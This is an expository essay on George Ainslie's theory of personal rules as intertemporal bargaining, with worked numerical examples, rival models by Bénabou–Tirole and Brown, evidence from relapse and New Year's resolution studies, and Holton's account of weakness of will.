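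For the woman with the monthly pairs, that plan is easily the most attractive. These are today's values for eleven pairs, the present one and the next ten:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| SS every time | 72.5 |
| LL every time | 72.7 |
| SS today, LL every time after that | 89.4 |

The bundle made LL win by only 0.2, and it did so by ruling out the third plan. If she can decide about each pair as it comes, she can take the 50 now and still get the whole benefit of her future patience.

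In thirty days, the woman will face a new SS worth 50, and the best plan will again be to take it and start waiting next time. If she follows this plan on every occasion, she will never wait. Ainslie calls this the "obvious hitch" in choosing by categories, and O'Donoghue and Rabin expected their procrastinators to reason this way. A therapist who wanted to use bundling would have the same problem, because she can't make a smoker's choice about one cigarette determine all the others or control when the damage occurs.

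## How a personal rule binds without outside enforcement

The most attractive plan for the woman with the monthly pairs is to take the smaller, sooner reward (SS) today and wait for the larger, later one (LL) every time after that. But the plan's value depends on her carrying it out, and Ainslie argues that taking SS today gives her a reason to doubt that she will.

People can't be certain what they will choose in the future. Ainslie and Monterosso argue in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* that a person's best way to predict how she will handle a future temptation is to see how she handles a similar one now. If the drinker pours herself wine tonight, she should expect to pour it tomorrow too, since tomorrow evening will be much like this one. The clear mornings she was looking forward to now seem less likely, so she values the prospect of them less. Because this loss comes tonight, while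 the bottle is still on the counter, and not years later when her health fails, it can count against drinking the wine.

In recursive self-prediction, a person forecasts her future choices from her present one, and the forecast affects the present choice. A drinker who sees what pouring the wine would imply about the coming weeks, and dislikes it, may put the bottle away for that reason. If she does, she has grounds for a more favorable forecast.

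### How much a lapse has to cost

Ainslie gives this argument in words, but it is easy to write as a formula. Let p_keep be the probability that she will choose LL in later pairs, as she sees it, if she keeps her rule today. Let p_lapse be the same probability if she breaks it. To keep things simple, suppose each probability is the same for all the later pairs, and that she takes SS whenever she doesn't choose LL. Let G be the discounted surplus of the later pairs, meaning the total by which LL leads SS in them, valued today. Keeping the rule is worth

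LL today + SS in every later pair + p_keep·G

and breaking it is worth

SS today + SS in every later pair + p_lapse·G

The middle terms cancel, so she keeps the rule if

(p_keep − p_lapse)·G > SS today − LL today

In the example, the right-hand side is 50 − 33.3, or 16.7. With ten later pairs, G is 16.9, so ten pairs are enough only if a lapse would remove almost all her confidence that she will wait in later choices. If she would be certain of waiting after keeping the rule, but would put her chance of waiting at 2 percent after a lapse, she takes the 50. If a lapse would only halve her confidence, G has to exceed 33.3, which takes 81 pairs.

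| Confidence after a lapse, starting from certainty | Later pairs needed | Time they cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 months |
| 10% | 13 | 13 months |
| 25% | 21 | 21 months |
| 50% | 81 | 6.7 years |
| 75% | about 4,470 | 367 years |

The numbers climb so quickly because each additional pair adds less to G than the one before. A rule about monthly choices therefore works only if a lapse would seriously damage her confidence. Frequent temptations are easier to handle. For the drinker with a k of 0.1 per hour, the next five evenings were enough when one choice settled them all. If a lapse would only halve her confidence, she needs fourteen evenings.

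Only the gap between the two probabilities matters. A drop from 100% to 50% has the same effect as a drop from 50% to zero. Someone who is already sure she will fail has nothing to lose by lapsing, and neither does someone who would stay just as confident after any number of lapses.

A personal rule is in this sense a bet. The woman gives up an advantage of 16.7 today for a better chance of getting the later surplus. She loses the bet if she waits today but gives in next month anyway.

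The account also suggests why some rules seem to take no effort. Ainslie cites a 2005 study by Dar and colleagues in which Orthodox Jews who never smoked on the Sabbath reported that abstaining took little effort, even though some smoked on other days. He uses this finding against economic models in which self-control consumes a kind of fuel, and more attractive temptations require more of it. In his view, people who are confident of keeping a rule find it easier to keep. But a Sabbath smoker would also have to face his family and congregation, so the rule isn't purely self-enforced.

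### Bargaining with later selves

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, each may cooperate for fear that the other will punish a defection next time.

Ainslie thinks the drinker is in a similar position toward herself on later evenings. Each evening she would most like to drink that night and abstain afterward, but she would rather abstain every evening than drink every evening. He compares her rule to the restraint of countries that have nuclear weapons but don't use them because using one could lead to widespread nuclear war.

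The comparison breaks down over punishment, because nothing the drinker does tomorrow can take away the wine she had tonight. Ainslie accepts this and calls the game a modified prisoner's dilemma. He says a recovering alcoholic refuses a drink because drinking would make her future sobriety less believable, not because her future self would retaliate. Without the prospect of staying sober, she has little reason to abstain now. If she lapses tonight, she may drink tomorrow because abstaining seems likely to be wasted. This loss of confidence has the same effect as retaliation would.

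The economist Alexander Brown doubts that this is enough. In *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory* (2008), he argues that the rule fails if one reasons backward from the last choice. On the last evening, the drinker has no later evenings to protect, so she drinks regardless of what she did before. The evening before, she knows she will drink on the last evening anyway, so she has no reason to abstain then either. The same argument applies to every earlier evening, including tonight.

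With the monthly pairs, G is less than 16.7 once fewer than ten pairs remain after the present one, so the woman prefers SS even if a lapse would destroy all her confidence. She will therefore take SS on each of the last ten occasions. Knowing this, she also takes SS on the occasion before those, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier occasion, back to the present.

This argument needs a known last choice to start from. Without one, a drinker has a reason to abstain tonight if she expects to stay sober only by doing so, but a reason to drink if she expects to drink every evening regardless. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so knowing her incentives isn't enough to predict what she will do. Ainslie and Monterosso compare her to investors who notice a small fall in a share price and can't be sure in advance whether they will take it as a signal to sell everything.

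Most people don't know which drink or cigarette will be their last temptation, so the unravelling may matter less in practice than in theory. People also don't seem to reason backward very strictly. Brown notes that players who know when a repeated prisoner's dilemma will end often cooperate until shortly before the end.

Forgiveness is a harder problem for Ainslie. When one person cheats another, the victim may have reasons to go on punishing the cheater. The drinker has no such reason the morning after a lapse, when she would be better off recovering her confidence immediately. But if she expected the night before that she could do this, she would expect to lose nothing by drinking, and the rule wouldn't restrain her. So Ainslie's account works only if she has to stay sober to regain her confidence and can't simply decide to regain it.

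### The smoker and the angel

The psychologist John Monterosso devised a thought experiment to show that people treat their choices as precedents. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that, whatever she does now, she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow on. Turning down the cigarette then seems pointless. Suppose the angel instead tells her that, whatever she does now, she will never smoke again after today. The cigarette then seems harmless, so she again has little reason to turn it down.

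In the formula, the angel has made p_keep and p_lapse equal, both zero in one case and both one in the other, so the later surplus drops out of her decision. The same would happen if he gave her a fixed 40 percent chance of smoking tomorrow. Abstaining seems worth the effort only if her present choice could affect her later ones. Ainslie and Monterosso conclude that the cigarette matters to her as a precedent, since its physical effects on her later choices can't explain its importance.

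The example does not fully support this conclusion. One cigarette might also make the next one harder to refuse by reviving her craving for nicotine. The angel's promise rules out this effect too, because he fixes her future smoking whatever she does now. A smoker who worried only about nicotine, and had never thought about precedents, would therefore light up in both cases.

A better test would have the angel promise the smoker that this cigarette will leave no craving behind, but tell her nothing about whether she will smoke tomorrow. If she still felt that smoking it would put her attempt to quit at risk, a good explanation would be that she sees it as a precedent for later choices.

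Ainslie says that people rarely describe their choices as test cases when asked directly, and insist that their will can't be broken down. He thinks they recognize the process only through examples like this one. That may be true, but it means that what people ordinarily say about willpower doesn't give his theory much support.

### Telling people that a choice sets a precedent

The most direct experimental evidence comes from Kirby and Guastello's study of students choosing between sums of money. The experimenters told one group, which chose freely each week, that the present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time." These students were more patient than those who weren't told this, but less patient than those who chose for all five weeks at once. Ainslie doesn't say whether the suggestion had the same effect when the reward was pizza.

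Hofmeyr and colleagues used the same sentence in Cape Town. It made the ten or so smokers who heard it more patient, but it did not have this effect on the non-smokers.

Under the formula, the suggestion should produce a result between those of free choice and full bundling. Bundling sets p_keep to one and p_lapse to zero, because the experimenter makes the first choice count for every week. The suggestion can widen the gap between p_keep and p_lapse, but a student who hears it still knows she will be free to choose differently next week.

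A simpler explanation, though, is that students who hear that this choice indicates all the others may take it as a hint that the experimenters want them to be sensible. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could ask students, before and after they hear the suggestion, how likely they are to wait next week if they wait today, and how likely if they don't. If the suggestion works as Ainslie thinks, it should widen the gap between those two forecasts, and the students whose gap widens most should be the ones who become more patient.

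The smokers' result is also hard to explain by strict backward reasoning. Hofmeyr and colleagues told people to expect between four and six choices, so everyone knew there would be no seventh. Brown's argument implies that none of these choices should have mattered as a precedent.

Ainslie has acknowledged that there is little direct evidence for his account of personal rules. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* (2001), he wrote that the existence of personal rules as he understood them "isn't proven", and he supported it only with the shape of the discount curves and the effect of bundling. In 2012, even with the results of the suggestion experiments, he thought the best evidence might be that his theory needs fewer assumptions than its rivals.

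### Evidence and causes

The philosopher Michael Bratman has objected that a choice can be evidence of what someone will do later without influencing it. Suppose a man has a policy of drinking one glass of wine with dinner, and tonight he wants a second. If drinking it would merely reveal that he is the kind of person who drinks two, refusing spares him bad news about himself but doesn't make him any more likely to refuse tomorrow. Avoiding that news therefore gives him no reason to refuse tonight.

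In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) considers a man whose policy is to stop after one glass. Philosophers commonly assume that what it is rational for someone to do depends on how he ranks his options when he acts. If the man now ranks a second glass above stopping, it is hard to see how following his policy could be rational. Bratman then asks why the present ranking should always determine what is rational.

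In *Strength of Will*, the British philosopher Richard Holton raises a similar doubt about evidence. He states Ainslie's idea as two conditionals: if I hold out now, I will hold out in the future, and if I don't, I won't. These might tell a person something about what she is like, but Holton asks whether the information is accurate. He compares her situation to Newcomb's problem, in which a billionaire lets someone take either box A alone or both box A and box B. Box B contains $1,000. The billionaire predicted theezperson's choice last night, and his predictions are correct 99.9 percent of the time. He put $1 million in box A if he expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if he expected her to take both.

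Someone who treats her choice as evidence of what box A contains expects an average of $999,000 from taking box A alone and only $2,000 from taking both boxes, so she takes just box A. But the money is already in place, so taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whatever box A contains. If abstaining tonight only shows that the drinker is strong-willed, then abstaining in order to have a sober future looks like giving up the extra $1,000 by taking only box A.

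One reply draws on Ainslie and Monterosso, who reject the traditional view that a person can't both predict a decision and make it. They say that under hyperbolic discounting the prediction becomes part of the decision. Unlike the contents of the box, tomorrow's choice isn't settled yet. The drinker will make it herself, remembering what she did tonight. If she remembers drinking, she will be less confident of staying sober and so have less reason to refuse the next glass, which makes tonight's lapse a cause of later drinking as well as evidence of it.

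This seems like the right kind of answer, but it doesn't explain why the memory of one evening should change her confidence. If she already knows exactly how strong-willed she is, she learns nothing new from a lapse. The lapse would then matter only because she expected it to. That is possible as long as there is no known last choice, but it makes the rule look rather arbitrary.

Also, if the drinker abstains just to improve tomorrow's forecast and remembers that reason tomorrow, she shouldn't take her abstinence as very good evidence of a strong will.

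### Learning about oneself from past choices

In 2004 the French economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole published a model that deals with both difficulties. They use the β-δ formula and assume that people don't know their own willpower. According to Ainslie, they also assume "an imperfect recall of past motives and feelings". A woman remembers that she stayed sober last Friday, but not how badly she wanted a drink, so she has to infer how strong her will is from what she did.

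In Brown's summary of the model, a person's willpower is either high or low and never changes. Someone with low willpower may still resist temptation, because this can mislead her later selves into thinking her willpower is high. She gains from their mistake because confidence makes them more willing to take on efforts that benefit them only if they persevere. In this model, a personal rule is a description of what each type of person does when resisting is easy and when it is hard. The rule lasts only if each self does the best she can given her beliefs, and those beliefs fit how each type behaves.

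A simplified case shows how much one choice can reveal. Suppose the drinker thinks there is an even chance that she has high willpower, and that people with high willpower always abstain. If people with low willpower never abstained, one sober evening would prove that hers was high. If they abstained half the time, Bayes' rule would raise her confidence only to

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

If people with low willpower always abstained, she would learn nothing from a sober evening and would still put the probability that her willpower is high at one half. So she does allow for the possibility that she abstained only to make a good impression on herself. But as long as people with low willpower sometimes drink, she would learn from a lapse that she is one of them, which gives her a reason to avoid lapsing.

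In the model, a personal rule can also work when the person knows which choice will be the last. A person with low willpower drinks on the last evening because she has no reputation to protect. On earlier evenings she may abstain, because her choice still affects what she will believe about herself the next day.

Ainslie accepts most of the conclusions of Bénabou and Tirole's model but finds their derivation roundabout. He thinks they had to add ignorance and forgetting because a β-δ discounter who could foresee her temptations would allow for them in advance. He argues that hyperbolic discounting gives people a reason to bargain with their later selves without these additions. But in his own account people also predict their choices imperfectly, and he doesn't explain what they learn from each choice. Bénabou and Tirole do explain this, and their explanation doesn't depend on β-δ discounting,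 because a hyperbolic discounter could also forget her motives.

Brown avoids the problem of evidence by assuming that each choice changes the next temptation. In his example, someone chooses between a donut and a grapefruit at breakfast. Eating the donut lowers her β for the next day, and eating the grapefruit raises it. Let the donut be worth 6 immediately and the grapefruit 10 later, and let δ be 1. Suppose that her β is now 0.55, and that the donut would lower it to 0.45 and the grapefruit would raise it to 0.65.

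With one breakfast left, the grapefruit is worth 5.5 to her and the donut is worth 6, so she eats the donut. With two left, she knows a grapefruit today will lead to another tomorrow, and a donut today will lead to another donut. Two grapefruits are worth 0.55 × 20, or 11, and two donuts are worth 6 + 0.55 × 6, or 9.3, so she eats the grapefruit. She is more patient because her choice affects the next one, even though she knows when the choices will end. Brown's model also produces procrastination. If one donut would still leave her β high enough to choose grapefruit on the remaining days, she may eat the donut first.

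Brown relies mainly on research suggesting that willpower grows with exercise, like a muscle. Ainslie is skeptical of the muscle theory because people who merely expect a demanding task lose as much self-control as people who have just finished one. That is evidence against willpower getting tired, but it doesn't directly challenge the claim that practice strengthens it. Brown also points out that ordinary habit formation would be enough for his model.

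A forgotten lapse would help to distinguish between the two models. If the drinker had so much wine that she couldn't remember the evening, and nobody told her about it, Bénabou and Tirole's model would predict that she loses no confidence. Brown's model would predict that she still finds wine harder to refuse the next evening.

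## How personal rules fail

The woman with the monthly pairs keeps her rule only while the later surplus, G, multiplied by the drop in confidence that a lapse would cause, is greater than the 16.7 she would gain today. So the rule fails if that drop is small enough, and the easiest way to shrink it is to decide that this occasion doesn't count.

### Exceptions

Suppose today is her birthday and she has 81 monthly choices after today's, which makes G about 33.4. She decides to take the smaller, sooner reward (SS) on birthdays and wait for the larger, later one (LL) otherwise. If she really does this, she loses the surplus from one later choice in twelve, which is worth about 1.6 today. Even with an excuse that came up every second month, she would lose about 15.5, which is less than the 16.7 she gains.

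An exception does little harm if a person can trust herself to make only that one. In Ainslie's example, an alcoholic reasons that drinking on New Year's Eve won't make her any less likely to stay sober for the rest of the year. But her birthday is just as good an excuse, and so is a friend's birthday or even a Saturday. If she notices this, she will take a drink on New Year's Eve as evidence that she drinks whenever she can find a reason, and she will lose about as much confidence as she would after an ordinary lapse.

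Ainslie concludes that temptation depends less on how near the smaller, sooner reward is than on whether the person can see the present case as an exception. This makes his theory more realistic but harder to test. The discount curve alone predicts that the woman will switch five days before the smaller reward is due. If she has a rule, she may hold out until she finds an excuse to break it, and an observer can nearly always identify an excuse after the fact.

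Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, show that the same excuse can be harmless for one person and damaging for another. Someone who gives in on a stressful day has to decide whether to blame her will or the stress. If she expects even strong-willed people to give in on such days, she learns little about herself from the lapse, so she has little reason to resist. If she expects them to hold out, she will see the lapse as a sign of weak will, which gives her a reason to resist. Either way of interpreting a lapse can therefore sustain itself.

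In their model, people also restrain themselves more when they are likely to be reminded of their lapses, so keeping a record should help. Cheever kept one for years, but it evidently wasn't enough.

### When a lapse counts

Suppose the woman would be certain of waiting in later months if she waited today, and only 45 percent confident if she didn't. By lapsing she would lose 0.55 × 33.4, or 18.4, which is more than 16.7, so she waits. Then one month SS is unusually large, and she takes it, which lowers her confidence to 45 percent. The next month SS is back to its normal size, but one month of waiting would raise her confidence only to 65 percent, while another lapse would lower it to 30. The difference is worth 11.7 to her, which is less than 16.7, so she lapses again.

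She lapses a second time because her confidence returns slowly. If a single month of waiting restored all of it, she would have more at stake after a lapse than before, and she would go straight back to her rule. Ainslie's account depends on this slow recovery, but the rate of recovery is a fact about people that can't be derived from the discount curve.

A person can also limit the damage by giving up on the area where she keeps failing. In another of Ainslie's examples, a student means to speak up in class and loses her nerve. She could take this as a sign that she will never manage to speak in class, that she can't overcome her shyness anywhere, or even that she can't face any of her fears. If she settles on "I can't talk in class", she gives up whatever she would have gained by speaking, but she learns nothing new the next time she stays silent, and she keeps her confidence in other situations.

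This could explain why someone is disciplined about money but has little self-control with food. A simpler explanation is that she discounts food more steeply than money.

### Why "none" is easier to defend than "less"

A dieter has to eat something, so her rule must set a limit, and there are always nearby limits she could adopt instead. If she allows herself 1,800 calories a day and eats 1,850, she can adopt 1,850 as her new limit and be almost as confident of keeping it. Tomorrow she can do the same with 1,900. Each step reduces her expected future reward very little, but together they undo the diet.

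A limit of zero drinks differs from other limits because a drinker who allows herself one drink can't easily say why she shouldn't have two. Ainslie calls a boundary like zero a bright line. Groups such as Alcoholics Anonymous advise members to admit they are helpless against alcohol, which Ainslie interprets as a way of protecting the line. A member who believes that she always loses when she bargains over exceptions will treat every drink as a threat to her whole sobriety.

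Ainslie supports the idea with success rates. He says most smokers eventually quit for good, as do about half of alcoholics, but only 5 percent of overweight dieters keep the weight off long term. His sources for these figures date from 1975 to 2002.

More recent figures for smokers look much worse. According to *Understanding the role of cessation fatigue in smoking relapse*, 95 percent of unassisted attempts to quit end in relapse. Even with the best combination of medication and behavioral treatment, only about 30 percent of smokers are abstinent after a year, according to *Reasons for smoking relapse according to time since quit attempt*. *Rationalizations and identity conflict following smoking relapse* cites studies in which 75 percent of smokers who had abstained for four weeks still relapsed within the first year.

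These are rates for single attempts, whereas Ainslie's claim is about what smokers eventually manage. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a smoker would need 14 attempts to have a better than even chance of quitting. At 30 percent, she would need two. So Ainslie may still be right about smokers, but many of them cross the bright line several times before they quit for good.

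His contrast with dieters looks weaker, however. The success rate he gives for dieting is about the same as that of a single unaided attempt to stop smoking, so he may have been comparing smokers' success over a lifetime with dieters' success on a single diet. The figures for drinkers and dieters also come from 1991 or earlier, before the appetite-reducing drugs that now help many people lose weight.

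Smoking and overeating differ in other ways too. The acute phase of nicotine withdrawal lasts about four weeks, but a dieter gets hungry every day. It would be fairer to test bright lines on a single temptation, by randomly assigning some drinkers to give up alcohol and others to keep to two drinks a day, and seeing which group keeps its rule longer.

### Rules that work too well

In *The Downside of Willpower* (2001), a chapter of *Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie argues that personal rules are the most powerful defense against hyperbolic discounting and also the one most likely to damage a person's long-term interests. For example, a woman who would lose 18.4 units of expected future reward by lapsing will turn down anything that gains her less than that today, even when there is no larger reward to wait for. She refuses a harmless glass of champagne at her daughter's wedding because she might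 take drinking it as a sign that she will lapse next week. Her choices matter more to her as precedents than for what they bring her, which Ainslie links to compulsiveness.

Bénabou and Tirole reach a similar conclusion. In their model, someone can be so afraid of looking weak to herself that she treats every decision as a test of her will, even when little is at stake or she wouldn't have wanted to hold back anyway. They suggest miserliness, workaholism and anorexia as examples. Such behavior is more likely when a person has little confidence in her will and can't easily check her excuses afterward. A runner with a broken leg can rest because she will still believe that excuse next month, but a runner who feels exhausted may run anyway because she won't be sure later how tired she was.

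Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments by Kivetz and Simonson as evidence that people expect to be too strict with themselves. People chose in advance which prize they would receive if they won a lottery. About a quarter preferred a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, to cash of equal or greater value. When the alternative to cash was credit toward grocery bills, 92 percent took the cash. Those who chose the luxury explained that they would otherwise have spent the money on things like rent. They were precommitting to enjoy themselves, which an ordinary present-biased person would never need to do. But someone who was thrifty from upbringing or worry, with no fear of setting a precedent, could make the same choice.

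### How long New Year's resolutions last

For *The resolution solution* (1988), Norcross and Vangarelli followed 200 people who had made New Year's resolutions. For *A large-scale experiment on New Year's resolutions* (2020), Oscarsson, Carlbring and colleagues recruited 1,066 people in Sweden during the last week of 2016. During the following year, participants rated how well they were keeping their resolutions, and the researchers counted a rating of 70 percent or more as success.

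| Time since New Year | Norcross and Vangarelli | Oscarsson and colleagues, of those who answered | Oscarsson and colleagues, of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 77% | – | – |
| 1 month | 55% | 89% | 79% |
| 3 months | 43% | 75% | 51% |
| 6 months | 40% | 68% | 39% |
| 1 year | – | 55% | 38% |
| 2 years | 19% | – | – |

The last column treats everyone who didn't answer as having failed, so it gives the lowest possible success rates. At three months, the Swedish researchers surveyed only the 670 people who were receiving some support.

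Resolutions fail fastest at the start. In Norcross and Vangarelli's group, the share of people keeping their resolutions fell 23 percentage points in the first week and only 3 between the third month and the sixth. Ainslie's theory could explain this, since each kept promise should make a person more confident of keeping the next. But the same pattern would appear if nobody's confidence changed and some people were more likely to give up than others. If half of a group has an even chance of giving up in any week and the other half has a one percent chance, the group will shrink fast and then slowly, as the people most likely to fail drop out. Sozou derived his hyperbola from a mixture of constant risks by the same reasoning. The curve could also arise because people forgot their resolutions or had been too optimistic about them.

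People who make resolutions do seem more likely to change. In a later study that Oscarsson and colleagues describe, Norcross and two coauthors compared 159 people who had made resolutions with 123 who wanted to change something later. After six months, 46 percent of those with resolutions reported success, compared with 4 percent of the others. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2008) cautions that participants judged their own success and that repeated calls from the researchers might have encouraged them to persevere. Those who wanted to change later were also probably less eager to change than those who started on January 1.

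Oscarsson and colleagues found that 59 percent of people who resolved to do something succeeded, compared with 47 percent of those who resolved to avoid something. This seems to count against bright lines, because a resolution to avoid something can be as clear as "no sweets", while "exercise more" has no clear boundary. However, a vague resolution is easier to rate as kept, and people chose their own resolutions, so this is not a clean comparison.

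The researchers did assign the support at random. They advised one group to set specific, measurable goals and interim goals. That group did no better than people with no support, and a group that got less advice did best. This is disappointing for anyone who thinks clear limits are the key, though the advice also covered much else. Of the earlier studies that Oscarsson and colleagues review, only one, by Marlatt and Kaplan, found that success depended on the subject of the resolution. People in that study did worse at losing weight than at keeping other resolutions, as Ainslie would expect.

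Gym attendance records track behavior without relying on what people report. In a 2006 study of 7,752 members of three American health clubs, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. They had evidently expected to go more often, as a naive hyperbolic discounter would, but so would someone who was just overoptimistic about how much free time she would have. Some may have chosen the flat fee to make each visit feel free. The averages don't show whether missing one visit made a member more likely to miss the next.

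None of these studies compared people's views of the same temptation from a distance and close up, so they can't show whether people gave in because the reward was near. The slips that Norcross and Vangarelli recorded typically followed stress, unpleasant emotions or a feeling of lacking control. In *Smoking relapse reasons among current smokers with previous cessation experience in Shanghai*, 35 percent of 838 relapsed smokers gave social reasons and 29 percent gave the discomfort of abstaining. A party puts cigarettes within reach, but people there may also relapse because they have an excuse or because others are smoking.

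### After the first lapse

Addiction researchers have looked more directly at whether one lapse leads to another. The American psychologist Alan Marlatt and his colleagues described an abstinence violation effect, a reaction to a first lapse that can turn it into a full relapse. *Relapse Prevention*, an overview of Marlatt's model, explains that a drinker who blames herself for a lapse may feel guilty and drink more to escape the guilt, or may conclude that she has no willpower and never will, and give up trying. The second reaction is very close to Ainslie's loss of confidence, but the first doesn't depend on her predicting her later choices.

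Shiffman, Gwaltney and their colleagues tracked changes in confidence by having smokers who were trying to quit report on it during their daily lives. *Relapse prevention for addictive behaviors* summarizes the results. Smokers were less confident on the day before a lapse, and those who were less confident in the days after it were more likely to relapse. One study also found that confidence rose while people abstained. Ainslie's account predicts this, while forgetting or overoptimism would not explain it.

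Craving might explain both the loss of confidence and the smoking, though. In one of the studies, smokers' confidence fell steadily as their urges grew and dropped abruptly when the urges peaked. A smoker whose cravings are getting worse may correctly predict that she will smoke without the prediction making her more likely to.

*Neuroadaptation in Nicotine Addiction* puts the chance of relapse after a former smoker's first cigarette at 95 percent and gives a purely chemical explanation. The nicotine suppresses her craving at first. In response, her brain undoes the changes that had kept craving down during abstinence, and the craving returns almost as strongly as when she first quit. Under this explanation, she would relapse in the same way even if she had never thought about precedents.

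In 1977 Maisto, Lauerman and Adesso found that craving depended on whether people believed they had drunk alcohol, not on whether they actually had. A drinker might crave more after a drink she believes is alcoholic because she has lost faith in her sobriety, or because she has learned to expect another drink after the first.

The interviews in *Vaping as an alternative to smoking relapse following brief lapse* come closer to the reasoning that Ainslie describes. One man remembered that in the past an occasional cigarette had become a couple more, and then ten a day. Drawing on memories like this, some of the former smokers believed that a single cigarette would take them straight back to smoking. That prediction helped them abstain, whether they were thinking of their willpower or of the nicotine.

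Some evidence also supports a role for guilt. *Examining Links Between Distinct Affective States and Tobacco Lapse* reports on 220 African American tobacco users who recorded their feelings while trying to quit. They were more likely to lapse when they felt more ashamed than usual, even after the researchers allowed for earlier lapses. If shame itself drives people back to smoking, one lapse could lead to another even in someone whose confidence hadn't changed.

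But many people lapse without collapsing. In Norcross and Vangarelli's study, 53 percent of those still keeping their resolutions after two years had slipped at least once, and the average number of slips was 14. A survey in the University of Washington's *How to keep up with those New Year's resolutions* (1997) found that only 40 percent of the people who achieved their main resolution had done so on the first attempt, and 17 percent had needed more than six attempts. These figures show that confidence can survive a lapse or come back after one, but not how common collapse is, because they leave out everyone who never recovered.

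In Marlatt's model, people who blame a lapse on a particular situation they handled badly are less likely to relapse than people who blame a permanent lack of willpower. But people also blame the situation to justify exceptions to their rules. Blaming the party the morning after can help a drinker keep her resolution, but if she already blames it on the way there, she has less reason to refuse the first drink.

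## Whether the person who lapses has changed her mind

At eight in the evening, with a k of 0.1 an hour, the drinker values the wine at 6 and the clear day at about 4.5. When she pours a glass, she breaks her resolution but takes what she prefers at that moment. In Ainslie's model she could hardly do otherwise, because a person always chooses the option with the higher present value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* recounts that Plato's Socrates denied that anyone freely does what he judges to be worse, and the model seems to rule this out too.

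If the person who lapses has changed her mind, hyperbolic discounting may explain only inconstancy rather than weakness of will. Someone who plans to eat at one restaurant and then goes to another because she now prefers the food there has changed her mind, and nobody would call her weak-willed. It isn't obvious how a drinker who breaks her resolution is different.

### Giving up a resolution too easily

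Holton (2003) argues in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that the drinker differs from the merely fickle diner because the drinker had made a resolution. She gave in to the very desire she had resolved against, so she can be weak-willed even if she sincerely thinks at eight o'clock that the wine is best. Holton had argued in 1999 that weak-willed people typically "fail to act on their intentions", a claim that Dodd (2007) examines in *Weakness of will as intention-violation*. Holton's 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, defines weakness of will as the "unreasonable revision" of a resolution under pressure from the desires it should have defeated.

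Holton imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but goes on eating it. The man is weak-willed if he keeps vowing to stop and keeps giving in to steak. If he cheerfully admits that he has never intended to stop, his behavior is odd, but he isn't weak-willed.

The word "unreasonable" matters because a preference reversal alone doesn't make someone weak-willed. Suppose someone resolves, just to see what it feels like, to go without water for two days, and after one day he is far thirstier than he expected. It would be stubborn to hold out, yet his discount curves could cross exactly as the drinker's do. To call someone weak-willed, we also have to think that she should have kept her resolution, and we can't learn that from a discount curve.

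One test is whether she has learned anything. Peterson and Vallentyne, whom Ainslie cites, think people should stick to a plan that was reasonable when they made it, unless they learn something unexpected that would have undermined it. The thirsty man has learned how bad the thirst is, but the drinker has learned nothing since breakfast, so on this view she should abstain.

The philosopher Alfred Mele argued that Holton's account leaves out part of what most people mean by weakness of will, which also includes the older idea of acting against one's judgment. May and Holton's *What in the world is weakness of will?* considers a smoker who admits that it would be best to quit but never resolves to. She acts against her judgment but has no resolution to break. May and Holton concluded that the ordinary notion is a cluster of features with no single definition, so neither Mele nor Holton had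 been quite right.

### Not asking the question again

Holton thinks the drinker makes her mistake before she pours the wine, when she starts to reconsider whether to abstain. Once she has suspended her resolution, she may judge that abstaining is better and drink anyway. Her desire to drink may instead corrupt her judgment, so that drinking seems best, or it may move her so fast that she never reaches a judgment. Holton compares her to someone who removes the bolts from a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water and then can't hold it back.

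She can't protect herself by refusing to think about wine, because trying to suppress a thought tends to bring it back. But Holton points out that reconsidering a resolution takes several steps, and people can stop partway. Similarly, someone who tries not to think of the number two will fail at once, but she can easily avoid working out a long multiplication.

Holton finds support in the American psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments with young children. A child could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait until an adult came in and get two. Children who could see either reward were much worse at waiting than those who could see neither, though Mischel had expected that reminding them of the larger reward would help. Successful children covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap.

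These results show that distraction helps, but they don't show why. Hiding the cookies may have kept the children from reconsidering, or it may have made them less hungry, as the arousal account would suggest. Holton himself grants that a child with a really good distraction no longer needs willpower.

### Looking straight at the temptation

Ainslie objects that people can also hold out while thinking about exactly what they are giving up. In 2009 Holton gave students a list of Ainslie's marks of the will, one of which is that willpower "requires no diversion of attention". In *Willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie quotes the psychologist William James, who wrote in 1890 that a resolute person holds both alternatives "steadily in view". Ainslie regards Holton's method as a sophisticated way of keeping temptation out of mind, and he doubts that it can last. If the drinker sits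 opposite an open bottle for three hours, she will sometimes ask herself whether resisting is worth the trouble, which means weighing the wine again.

Holton can accept part of this. He distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from rehearsing it. Rehearsing means reminding oneself of the resolution, and perhaps of the reasons for it, without suspending it. A smoker who has just quit has to rehearse, because she must keep checking that she hasn't picked up a cigarette out of habit. So the drinker may look at the bottle and remember why she is abstaining, as long as she doesn't reconsider whether to abstain.

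Ainslie and Holton disagree about what happens if she reconsiders her resolution. Ainslie's account implies that she should be safer the more clearly she sees everything that depends on tonight's choice, while Holton thinks she is in danger as soon as she starts weighing her options. A study by Karniol and Miller that Holton cites suggests that each may be right about different cases. When the reward for waiting was only about as attractive as the temptation, people who thought about the reward were more likely to give in. When the reward was much larger, thinking about it seemed to strengthen their resolve. A drinker who weighs an evening's wine against one clear morning may therefore talk herself into drinking, but weighing it against months of sobriety may help her resist.

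Holton takes a resolution to include a further intention not to let temptation change the original one. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that temptation can undermine this further intention just as easily. If wanting wine can change the drinker's mind about drinking, it can also change her mind about whether to reconsider.

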